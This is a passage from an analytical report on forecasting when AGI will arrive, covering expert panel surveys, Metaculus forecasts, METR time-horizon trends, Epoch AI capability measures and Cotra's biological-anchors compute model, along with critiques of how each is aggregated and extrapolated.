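The median of 2050 mentioned earlier comes from the same wave's question about AGI. To count as AGI, a system must meet the skill and cost conditions described earlier and be commercially available, so a laboratory's unreleased model doesn't count. It must also reach the standard in every mainly non-physical occupation, judged by how well people did the work in 2025. A footnote in the institute's summary instead describes the target as beating "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical tasks, which is a higher bar than beating the top 10%.

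The institute asked for two numbers. The first was the chance that most LEAP panellists will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%. The second was the year, *if* that happens. The median answer was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. "Experts expect AGI by 2050" drops the "if". To put it back, multiply each chance by 0.8:

| | If AGI comes before 2100 | Overall |
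|---|---|---|
| By 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| By 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| By 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| Before 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance by 2050 is therefore about 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance is 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 62.5%, which is halfway between the conditional figures for 2050 and 2065. If the probability is spread evenly over those years, that happens in about 2057. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median year of 2047, so their overall chance by 2047 is about 40%.

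This wrongly treats the medians as one person's view. In a hypothetical panel of three, the first member gives AGI a 95% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a 90% chance of arriving by 2050. The second member's answers are 80% and 40%, and the third's are 30% and 50%. The median answers are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the members' own overall chances of AGI by 2050 are 86%, 32% and 15%, with a median of 32%. To get the true figure for LEAP, the institute would have to multiply each panellist's two answers before taking the median.

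The closeness of LEAP's 2050 and AI Impacts' 2047 is partly luck. LEAP's target leaves out physical work, which should make it easier to reach, and its experts answered after two and a half more years of very fast progress, yet they gave a later date. The condition doesn't explain this, since removing it makes LEAP's date later still. More likely reasons are that LEAP surveys different people, including economists, and that its panellists must forecast when a majority of the panel will *agree* that AGI exists. A panellist who expects AGI in 2035, but expects colleagues to argue about it until 2040, should answer 2040.

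The institute settles forecasts by a later vote of the panel because experts can look at the same systems and disagree about whether AGI has arrived, as they did in the dispute over the *Nature* article. The vote also lets the institute reward good forecasts. However, it means that every answer mixes a belief about AI with a belief about other people's opinions.

### When a vote share became a probability

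That mixture led the institute to make an error in its first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). One question described three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer by itself. The institute asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030. The experts' average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute wrongly reported as the probability they gave to that scenario.

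Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that a share of votes isn't a probability. Two panellists could both answer 25% while expecting very different things. One thinks there is a one in four chance of spectacular progress, which everybody would recognise as rapid, and otherwise none. The other is sure that progress will be middling and that a quarter of the panel will call it rapid anyway, and so sees almost no chance that "rapid" wins the vote. Similarly, a candidate whom pollsters expect to get 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning.

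One of the report's authors at first defended the percentages as probabilities, provided that the text said "best matching". By early December 2025 the institute had changed the report and the launch post, *Introducing LEAP*. A writer called titotal, who seems to have helped persuade the institute, published a full breakdown of the error a few days later. According to the revised report, the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will say that AI most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. The correction doesn't affect the AGI dates, because for those the institute asked for the probability that more than half the panel will agree, which is a yes-or-no event.

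Critics also objected that the slow scenario wasn't slow. In it, AI does about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots make coffee, but respondents had no slower scenario to choose. The author replied that "best matching" covers anything slower, and that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already happened. That is a fair answer about the rules, but reading three scenarios with that one as the slowest may well still change a person's idea of ordinary progress. Respondents who disagree about what AI can do today will also choose different scenarios even if they expect the same amount of change.

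### Metaculus

On Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, anyone can enter a probability distribution for a question and revise it later, so the combined forecast changes continuously. The best-known question about AGI, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020), was posted in August 2020 and asks when someone will devise, test and publicly announce such a system.

The question has specific criteria, and a copy of it on another platform, Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, gives some of them in full. A single unified system has to reliably pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges try to catch it out and can send it text, images and audio. Longterm Wiki, a reference site, lists the other requirements as robotic ability and high scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and APPS, a set of programming problems. Its summary,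 written when OpenAI's o3 was a leading model, rated robotics and coding as the requirements furthest from being met. Coding has improved greatly since then, so robotics is probably the hardest one left. Software that could do every office job might still fail for lack of a capable robot. Longterm Wiki also notes that a system could pass every test but be unable to work independently enough to replace anyone.

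| Date of forecast | Median | Middle half of the distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | About 2070 | |
| Before October 2025, about 1,500 forecasters | April 2030 | October 2026 to April 2038 |
| Late October 2025 | June 2033 | October 2028 to June 2045 |
| March 2026 | September 2032 | |
| Second half of 2026, about 1,900 forecasters | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 |

The Metaculus median came forward by almost four decades from 2020 to early 2026, but not steadily. At some point before October 2025 it stood at April 2030, then moved back by about three years before coming forward again. The latest date is three years earlier than the one from October 2025 but seven months later than April 2030, so whether AGI appears to be getting closer depends on which earlier forecast is used for comparison.

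Anthony (2020) opened an easier Metaculus question, about "weakly general" AI, seven months before Barnett's. Its median has moved only from August 2027 in October 2025 to September 2027 on Metaculus's latest list, while the expected wait between the two milestones has shrunk from about six years to about three.

The same list has a third question, about how long superintelligence will take to follow weakly general AI. The median answer is 28 months. Added to the median date for weakly general AI, that gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for the first general AI. Adding medians is only a rough check, and only 357 people answered this question. The robotics requirement for general AI might also explain this result, if forecasters expect a superintelligence that can't yet meet it. But the platform doesn't require forecasters to give consistent answers across questions, and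 the page presents each median as if it were unrelated to the others.

### Who answers, and what they have read

In forecasts made within months of each other, the median date for AGI was 2047 among LEAP's superforecasters, assuming AGI arrives before 2100, and 2030 among Metaculus forecasters. Different definitions can't easily explain the 17-year gap, because only the Metaculus definition includes robotic ability, which should make its date later. Most of the gap probably comes from who took part. LEAP recruits its panel, while Metaculus forecasters choose the questions that interest them, and people who expect AGI soon may be more likely to choose this one.

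Sarma and colleagues raise a similar worry about surveys of AI researchers, which may over-represent people who are optimistic about their field. AI Impacts tries to prevent this by paying respondents and by describing the topic in its invitation only as the future of AI progress. It also compared the people who answered with those who didn't, where it could. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest but were only 84% as likely as average to respond, so correcting for this difference would make the survey's forecast slightly earlier.

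Researchers' views also differ by employer. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at leading AI companies. The company researchers may know more because they see unreleased models, or they may believe more readily in what they are building. Interviews can't separate these explanations. A survey that finds its respondents through published papers will miss company staff who don't publish, so its forecast date will be weighted towards academics' views.

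A date also doesn't show the reasoning behind it. Grace and colleagues asked how AI progress over the previous decade would have changed with half as much of each of five inputs, such as funding, researchers' effort or the fall in computing costs. The answers varied widely for every input. Respondents had very different views of what drives AI progress, but their answers to the HLMI question were only dates. Yet 44% said they did "not much" disagree with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would arrive.

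Even forecasters who agree about the near future can be decades apart on AGI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 did about as well on the year's questions as people who expected it later. They differ over what follows from better test results. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) brought together two such forecasters in November 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo gave a chance above 50% that, before 2029, AI would improve itself explosively until it was more competent than any human expert. Ege Erdil put the chance at around 20%, and his median for full automation was 2040. Both agreed that their probabilities weren't hugely different. A planner would learn more from their hour-long explanation of their reasoning than from either number, but a survey of thousands can't include explanations of that length.

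Averaging thousands of answers cancels out only the errors that people make independently, and these forecasters' errors are not independent because they use the same models, read the same news and can see other people's forecasts. AI Impacts' survey invitation links to the results of its earlier surveys, and Metaculus displays the crowd's forecast beside the form for entering your own.

Correlated errors can make an average much less accurate. Suppose each of 1,700 respondents is typically off by 20 years. If their errors are independent, the average will typically be off by 20 ÷ √1,700, or about six months. If any two people's errors have a correlation of 0.25, the average will typically be off by about 20 × √0.25, or ten years, and asking another million people would hardly help. Grace and colleagues report that the margin of error around the average in their own results was narrower in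 2023 than in 2022 because more people had answered, although respondents disagreed with each other as much as before.

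## Extrapolating a measured rate of capability growth

Some forecasters extrapolate the rate at which successive AI models improve on tests, because asking more people for their forecasts can't remove an error that they all share. They most often use the time horizon, the length of task that an AI can complete. The AI Futures Project called this measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, a critique of the measure.

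### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced METR's method. The method uses 170 tasks that a computer can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Picking out which of four files is a shell script takes a person about three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and drastically speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours.

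To get these times, METR had skilled professionals attempt the tasks. They made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which one very slow attempt affects less than it would an ordinary average. METR had no usable human times for 21 tasks, so its researchers estimated them.

Each AI model then attempted each task about eight times. Models succeed less often on longer tasks, and Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic (S-shaped) curve to that decline, separately for each model:

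chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon (the task length at which its chance of success is one half), and *β* sets how sharply that chance falls as tasks get longer. A model with a two-hour horizon and a *β* of 0.86 would succeed on 80% of 24-minute tasks and 20% of ten-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is five times shorter than its 50% horizon, which is typical of the models in the study, where the ratio was between four and six.

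In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) describes an AI's time horizon as the amount of human labour it can replace half the time. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to two hours of human work, not to how long the AI can work alone, and AIs usually finish much faster than people. An AI's success rate also varies widely among tasks of similar length. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

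### How fast the horizon has grown

Kwa and colleagues plotted each model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon. The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in 2025. On the fitted line, it doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, and the 80% horizon doubled at almost exactly the same rate. But o3 lay well above the line, which suggested that growth had sped up since 2024.

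METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) strengthened that suggestion. METR expanded the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31.

| Models and tasks | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025, original tasks | 207 days | 166 to 240 days |
| Since 2019, version 1.1 with older readings for the earliest models | 196 days | |
| Since 2023, version 1.1 | 131 days | 107 to 161 days |
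| Since 2024, version 1.1 | 89 days | |

The rate since 2024 is more than twice the rate since 2019, though it is estimated from fewer models. Some of the apparent speed-up came from changing the tasks. On the original suite, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The new suite lowered the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made growth between them look faster although the models had not changed.

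METR's newest results appear in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, which added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Both Faisal and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attribute a doubling time of about four months to METR's original chart, but the original figure was seven months. Comparing 3.6 months with four therefore leaves out most of the change.

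### From a rate to a date

The formula given earlier converts these rates into dates: the time needed is the doubling time × log₂(target horizon ÷ present horizon). The starting point here is February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 was released. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, puts that model's 50% horizon at about 12 hours. The target of one working month, or 167 hours, is 13.9 times as long, which is log₂(13.9) ≈ 3.8 doublings away.

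| Target horizon | Doublings from 12 hours | Doubling every four months | Doubling every seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working month (167 hours) | 3.8 | 15 months, May 2027 | 27 months, May 2028 |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 7.4 | 30 months, August 2028 | 52 months, June 2030 |

Kwa and colleagues (2025) expected AI to reach a time horizon of one working month between mid-2028 and mid-2031. If the horizon doubles every four months, AI would reach that point by mid-2027.

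The November results allow a rough check of the two rates. Going from 12 hours to a 40-hour week takes 1.7 doublings, so models should have reached 40 hours in September 2026 if doubling every four months, or in February 2027 if doubling every seven. GPT-6 Astra was new in September 2026, which fits the faster rate, although METR had changed the tasks again before it reported the results.

None of these dates is a date for AGI. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, extends METR's trend to a working day, week, month and year, and describes this as an extrapolation, "not a forecast of product replacement". To get an AGI date from the trend, a forecaster must also choose a horizon, such as one year, at which an AI would count as AGI. None of the AGI definitions compared at the start mentions task length, and METR tests mostly software skills.

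Because the formula uses a logarithm, small disagreements about the threshold matter little. Raising the threshold from one working year to two adds one doubling, or four months at the faster rate. Raising it from a month to a year adds 14 months at that rate and 25 at the slower one. The threshold also includes a success rate. Since 80% horizons are four to six times shorter, requiring 80% reliability adds another 2 to 2.6 doublings, or eight to ten months at the faster rate. Many jobs need far more than 80% reliability, but METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, all of them very short.

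### How well anyone knows the starting point

The 12-hour figure for Claude Opus 4.6 has a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper bound is 12.5 times the lower, or 3.6 doublings, which would take more than a year even at the four-month rate. At that rate, the horizon would reach a working month in July 2026 if it started from 66 hours, and in October 2027 if it started from 5.3 hours.

The interval is so wide because the model passes almost every task in the test. To find the length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. Version 1.1 of the test has few very long tasks, and people had completed only five of the 31 longest under timed conditions, so METR estimated the lengths of the other 26. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

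The obvious remedy is to use longer tasks, but timing people on them is slow and expensive. Having four people each attempt 20 month-long tasks would take more than 13,000 hours, over five times as long as all the attempts in the original study. For the November update, METR estimated most of the human times instead of measuring them, so the newest results cover longer tasks but are based on less reliable data.

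The growth rate of the time horizon is more certain than its level. Kwa and colleagues explain that an unusually easy set of tasks raises every model's horizon without making the trend much steeper. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested this by including the uncertainty in human task times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves changed more. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the four-month doubling time, an error of that size moves a forecast date by about five months.

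ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people. If it did, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, so the measured horizons of the newest models would be too low and true growth would be faster than the chart shows.

A doubling of the time horizon may also represent more progress at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

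This casts some doubt on the growth of 2023 and 2024, when the leading models crossed that flat stretch. But growth didn't slow down afterwards. In version 1.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, has a horizon of one hour. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours a year later, which means the horizon doubled every 3.3 months. Even the bottom of its interval implies a doubling every five months. Difficulty could flatten or steepen again among month-long tasks, where there is little data.

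### Choosing a growth curve

The calculations so far use exponential growth, in which every doubling takes equally long. Some forecasters expect the doublings to get shorter. Suppose the first takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The total time is 4 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) months. The infinite series in brackets adds up to 10, so infinitely many doublings would fit into 40 months, and the horizon would become infinite in June 2029.

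| Target horizon, from 12 hours in February 2026 | Every doubling takes four months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| Working month | 15 months | 13 months |
| Working year | 30 months | 22 months |
| 40-year career (80,000 hours) | 51 months | 30 months |
| Infinite | Never | 40 months |

The two curves reach the working-month threshold only two months apart, so the next year of data will hardly distinguish them, but they reach the career threshold almost two years apart. The choice of threshold also matters much less on the second curve, which reaches every threshold beyond a working year within 18 months.

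The timelines model behind *AI 2027* gave substantial weight to a curve of this kind. In June 2025 titotal, who later analysed the voting error in LEAP's report, published a critique of the model. Its objections included that the curve came with little justification and that it largely fixed the date in advance, so that even an absurdly short present horizon would hardly have delayed the forecast. In the example above, starting from 12 seconds instead of 12 hours would delay a horizon of one working year by 47 months under steady doubling, but by only 13 months if each doubling took 10% less time than the last. The date in such a forecast depends mostly on the assumed curve and little on what AI can do today.

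Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that titotal had found some mistakes, most of which they would fix. They did not accept that these overturned their main conclusion, that AI better than the best human coders was a serious possibility by 2027. They defend the curve by arguing that long tasks may share the same few skills. Someone who can manage a one-year project needs to learn little more to manage a two-year one, whereas moving from hour-long to day-long tasks requires learning to plan and to recover from mistakes. They also argue that an AI that matched people at tasks of every length would have no finite horizon.

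That is a good reason to expect the line to bend upwards at some point, but it doesn't show that the bend has begun or that 10% is the right amount. titotal's point about the starting horizon also still holds for any curve with a built-in end date. The choice of curve can move a forecast by years. Kokotajlo's date for the Automated Coder was 2034 under steady exponential growth and late 2029 on his main assumptions.

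Past data are of limited help in choosing a growth curve. METR compared several curves for models released from 2019 to March 2025, and an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbolic curve, which also reaches infinity at a fixed date. Growth then sped up. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. If each doubling had taken 10% less time than the last, the doubling time would have fallen from 185 days to about 145 within a year, which is close to the 2025 estimate. But a single jump to a faster steady rate would fit the three estimates just as well. At the time, some people saw the measurements as evidence against *AI 2027*. A commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (2025) pointed out that GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, while the scenario's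 curve reached four hours by the end of that year.

### A second measure of the speed-up

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index provides a partly separate check. It combines many benchmarks into one score by estimating each model's ability and each test's difficulty jointly from the results. METR uses the same family of statistics but expresses difficulty in human time. Nguyen and Fithian observe that doing without human time lets Epoch AI combine many tests but makes the score harder to interpret. New tests can replace saturated ones without anyone spending months timing people. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at about 130 and GPT-5 at about 150. A forecaster could work out when models will reach 170, but nobody can say what such a model could do, so choosing a threshold for AGI is even harder than with time horizons.

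Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight curves to each of four measures: the index, METR's time horizon, a set of mathematics tests, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. To judge the curves, the paper fitted each one to the data up to a certain date, compared its predictions with the results from the following six months, then added the next result and repeated the process. This is a fairer test than checking which curve passes closest to all the points, because a flexible curve can fit past results well and still predict badly.

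Progress had clearly sped up on three of the four. The best predictor for those three was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. This only slightly favours a single change of pace around 2024 over doubling times that keep getting shorter, because several curves that bend continuously upwards did nearly as well. Epoch AI concludes that it can't determine a precise growth rate.

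WeirdML was the exception, with steady progress throughout. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and AI companies have not focused on training for those conditions. The three measures on which progress sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and companies can therefore train models by rewarding correct ones. The agreement between the index and METR's horizon is good evidence that AI progress on such work has sped up, but it does not show whether progress on other work has sped up as much.

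### From tests to messy work

METR says that an eight-hour horizon would not let AI automate all jobs. METR's test tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a definite test of success, while most jobs involve other people, unstated goals and results that a computer can't score. AI performs substantially worse when people judge the whole of its work instead of running an automatic test.

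Kwa and colleagues tried to measure this difference. They scored each task by how many of 16 "messy" features it had, such as limited resources or a changing environment. The average score was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Among tasks of similar length, the success rate fell by about eight percentage points for each extra point. Models had improved about as quickly on the messier tasks as on the cleaner ones, which gives some support for extending the trend. But even the messier half of the tasks is tidy compared with ordinary work.

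The time a task takes also depends heavily on how well the person knows the code. METR tested models on a few real problems from its own software and found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix them as the people who maintained the code. The models succeeded about as often as one would expect from the contractors' times. If that ratio also held for long projects, which nobody has shown, a "working month" on METR's scale would be one to four days of work for an experienced employee.

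Horizons also differ between fields. METR found similar exponential growth in other areas but very different horizon lengths, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. At a four-month doubling time, a tenfold increase takes about 13 months. A single horizon for AI therefore leaves out a gap of several years between the kinds of work it does best and worst.

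The judgement tasks in the November update were meant to test what the older suite left out. In one, models designed evaluations for METR to use in its own research. According to Faisal, none was good enough to use, but Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar", whereas every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are evidently improving at this kind of work, but METR has too few such tasks to calculate a doubling time for it.

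Data from inside AI companies show a much larger gap. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimated benchmark horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own research work. At an 80% success rate, the horizon on real tasks was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The benchmark estimates for the same models were 33 and 41 times as long. These ratios are rough because Naam converted scores on Epoch AI's index into time horizons instead of using METR's measurements, and because some of the tasks employees give an AI may be impossible.

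A planner needs to know whether that gap is stable. A constant 33-fold lag is about five doublings, which adds 20 months to every date at the four-month rate. Counting from October 2026, an 80% horizon of a working month would then arrive in about March 2028 on benchmarks and November 2029 on OpenAI's own tasks. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October. If it doubled every seven months instead of every four, that milestone would arrive in March 2032. Four months of data from one company can't establish a rate, and the results on METR's messier tasks are evidence against a slower one. Regular measurements on internal tasks from several companies would help settle the question more than extending the benchmark trend again.

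## Forecasting from computing power

Extrapolating test results requires no theory of why AI improves, so it can't show what would make the rate change. Forecasts from computing power start from a cause. They rest on three premises:

1. An AI's capability depends on its effective compute, which is the computing power that goes into training it multiplied by gains in how efficiently algorithms use that power. If a new method gets the same result from half as many operations, effective compute has doubled.
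2. Effective compute grows at a rate that people can predict.
3. AGI needs an amount of effective compute that people can estimate.

The date then follows from the same formula as for time horizons, with effective compute in place of task length.

Sarma and colleagues consider compute trends informative because the trends follow from hardware economics and large investments, but warn that the same inputs can produce different capabilities. The third premise is the hardest to defend because there is no agreed example of an AGI to measure. Forecasters have used the human brain instead.

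Early forecasts of this kind compared the computing power of machines with the number of operations a brain performs each second. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec used this method in 1988 to forecast AGI for 2010, and in 1999 to forecast it for 2040. In about 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each used the same method to forecast AGI for the late 2020s.

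### Cotra's biological anchors

A computer fast enough to run a brain-sized model is of little use until someone has trained the model. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Cotra (2020) therefore estimated the compute needed for training. She wanted to predict when a single project could afford to train a "transformative model", whose copies would together amount to transformative AI.

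Cotra counted compute in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. For most of her estimates she used this formula:

training compute = FLOP per subjective second × seconds per trial × number of trials

A subjective second is the time a model needs to process what a person takes in during one second. Cotra's central guess was that a model would use 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, ten times her figure for the brain. The length of a trial, which she called the effective horizon, is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. It may be about a second for predicting the next word and months for learning a difficult skill. Training a model on 20 trillion trials of 1,000 subjective seconds each would take 10^16 × 1,000 × 2 × 10^13, or 2 × 10^32 FLOP. Trial length was Cotra's largest uncertainty, and she thought any value from one second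 to several years was plausible.

She used six "anchors" and weighted each by how likely she thought it was to be right. The medians below come from Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, and all assume the algorithms of 2020.

| Anchor | What it assumes | Median FLOP | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much compute as a brain performs from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, trials of up to 17 minutes | 10^32 | 20% |
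| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, trials of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, trials of 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 15% |
| Evolution | All the compute in animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | | 10% |

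The medians span 13 orders of magnitude. For the evolution anchor, Cotra treated the average ancestor as a nematode worm and assumed that about 10^21 of them were alive at any time. She ruled out anything below 10^23 FLOP, the amount DeepMind had used to train AlphaStar, which plays the video game *StarCraft II*. She reasoned that if so little were enough, some company would already have trained a transformative model or at least made a lot of money trying.

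Cotra then estimated when a project could pay for each amount of compute. She assumed that algorithms would double in efficiency every two to three years, that the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years, and that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the richest country. Together, these trends would increase effective compute about 2.5-fold a year. She put the chance of transformative AI at about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

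### Which inputs were wrong

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median to about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and 35% by 2036. The most important reason was that she now thought a model would only need to automate most AI research, rather than do almost everything a remote worker does, because much better AI would soon follow. Such a model might not need to learn new skills efficiently, which made it more plausible that short trials would be enough to train it.

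Cotra had also underestimated how much compute a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten. At 2.5-fold annual growth, this error delays a forecast by only about two and a half years. Her report had also assumed that training data grows more slowly than a model's size. Newer research showed that the two should grow in proportion, and correcting this makes the forecast later.

The update left the largest error, the estimate of algorithmic progress, in place. In February 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compared Cotra's inputs with measurements by Epoch AI. Spending and hardware prices had moved roughly as she expected, but algorithms had become about 3 times as efficient each year instead of the 1.3 times she had assumed. This error compounds to 65-fold after five years and more than 4,000-fold after ten.

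Cotra had warned that she spent the least time on this input. Her main source was a study of image classifiers, in which the compute needed to match AlexNet, a famous model from 2012, halved every 16 months, a 1.7-fold gain in efficiency each year. She lowered that rate because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a transformative model that nobody has built. Scott Alexander, the post's author, thinks matching AlexNet was the wrong measure because researchers had already made most of the easy gains on it. Even without Cotra's adjustment, the rate would have been far too low.

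Alexander also reports that a later model by Tom Davidson, which added the effect of AI on research, gives AGI in 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers. This seems to refer to *Takeoff speeds update*, from 2025. In that update, the new growth rates alone bring full automation of the economy forward from 2040 to late 2034. Assuming that AI systems of 2024 could already do 2.5% of AI research tasks gives 2032 on its own, and late 2028 when combined with the new growth rates. *Takeoff speeds update* acknowledges that this percentage is hard to ground in data. Better measurements of compute improved the forecast, but a guess about what AI could already do affected it at least as much.

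Cotra's probabilities should also have been more spread out. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety group, objected that she had used single values for uncertain inputs such as algorithmic progress. Her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates that many forecasters now regard as the middle of the range. A commenter under the Astral Codex Ten post suspected that social pressure had more or less fixed the answer near 2050, and that a better figure for algorithms would only have led her to adjust other inputs. Alexander replied that Cotra had little freedom in choosing that figure, because hers was the only real study of algorithmic progress at the time. His reply doesn't settle the matter, because the 2022 update shows that she could have reached a much earlier date by changing other inputs.

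### Does the brain fix the answer?

Correcting the inputs doesn't help if the third premise is false, as *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) argues. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, holds that brains and computers use resources so differently that how much one uses tells us almost nothing about how much the other needs. In his view, Moravec may have been right about the brain's speed but had no grounds for thinking that anyone with that much computing power would know how to build a mind. Cotra's model adds the numbers of parameters and trials, but Yudkowsky thinks the first successful AGI might not have properties that correspond to these.

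Yudkowsky also noted that forecasters tend to place AGI about 30 years away, as Cotra's median did. He expected her method to give dates that were too late, because people would find a cheaper route long before they could afford brute force.

Holden Karnofsky, Cotra's colleague at Open Philanthropy, accepts much of this. His *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* calls it unlikely that anyone will build transformative AI by the report's brute-force method. But if that method would work, the date when it becomes affordable is a soft upper bound, since a cheaper method could only bring transformative AI sooner. He judged that a project could afford almost any conceivably necessary training run by 2060, and as many computations as all animals in history have performed by 2100. He therefore put the probability of transformative AI at 10% or more by 2036, about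 50% by 2060 and about two in three by 2100, though he could sympathise with anything from 25% to 75% for 2060.

The two disagree most about whether brute force would work. Yudkowsky suspected that a GPT-style model scaled up to human size would stop improving at around the level of GPT-4, which did not yet exist. In his *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky says that something close to existing designs would be a strong contender, given enough compute and decades to improve them. Models have since gone far beyond GPT-4 and are still neural networks, which favours Karnofsky, although developers have also added training methods that Yudkowsky's remark didn't cover. Yudkowsky has done better on the dates so far, since few forecasters who expect current methods to succeed still have medians as late as 2050.

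Karnofsky's reading also holds despite the error about algorithms. If effective compute grows faster than Cotra assumed, an upper bound based on her figures is too loose but still valid. The bound is much less useful to someone who has to prepare for an early arrival, because it doesn't limit how soon a method that needs less compute might work.

### Current growth rates and the cost of an error

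Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on 5 November, estimates that training compute for leading language models is growing 5-fold a year (90% interval 4-fold to 6-fold), doubling every 5.2 months.

Algorithmic efficiency is harder to measure. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates that nearly agree. Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every 8 months, so efficiency grows 2.8-fold a year. Dario Amodei guessed about 4-fold, and another group of researchers found about 3-fold. This agreement may be falsely reassuring, since progress on easy and hard tasks can differ by a factor of ten.

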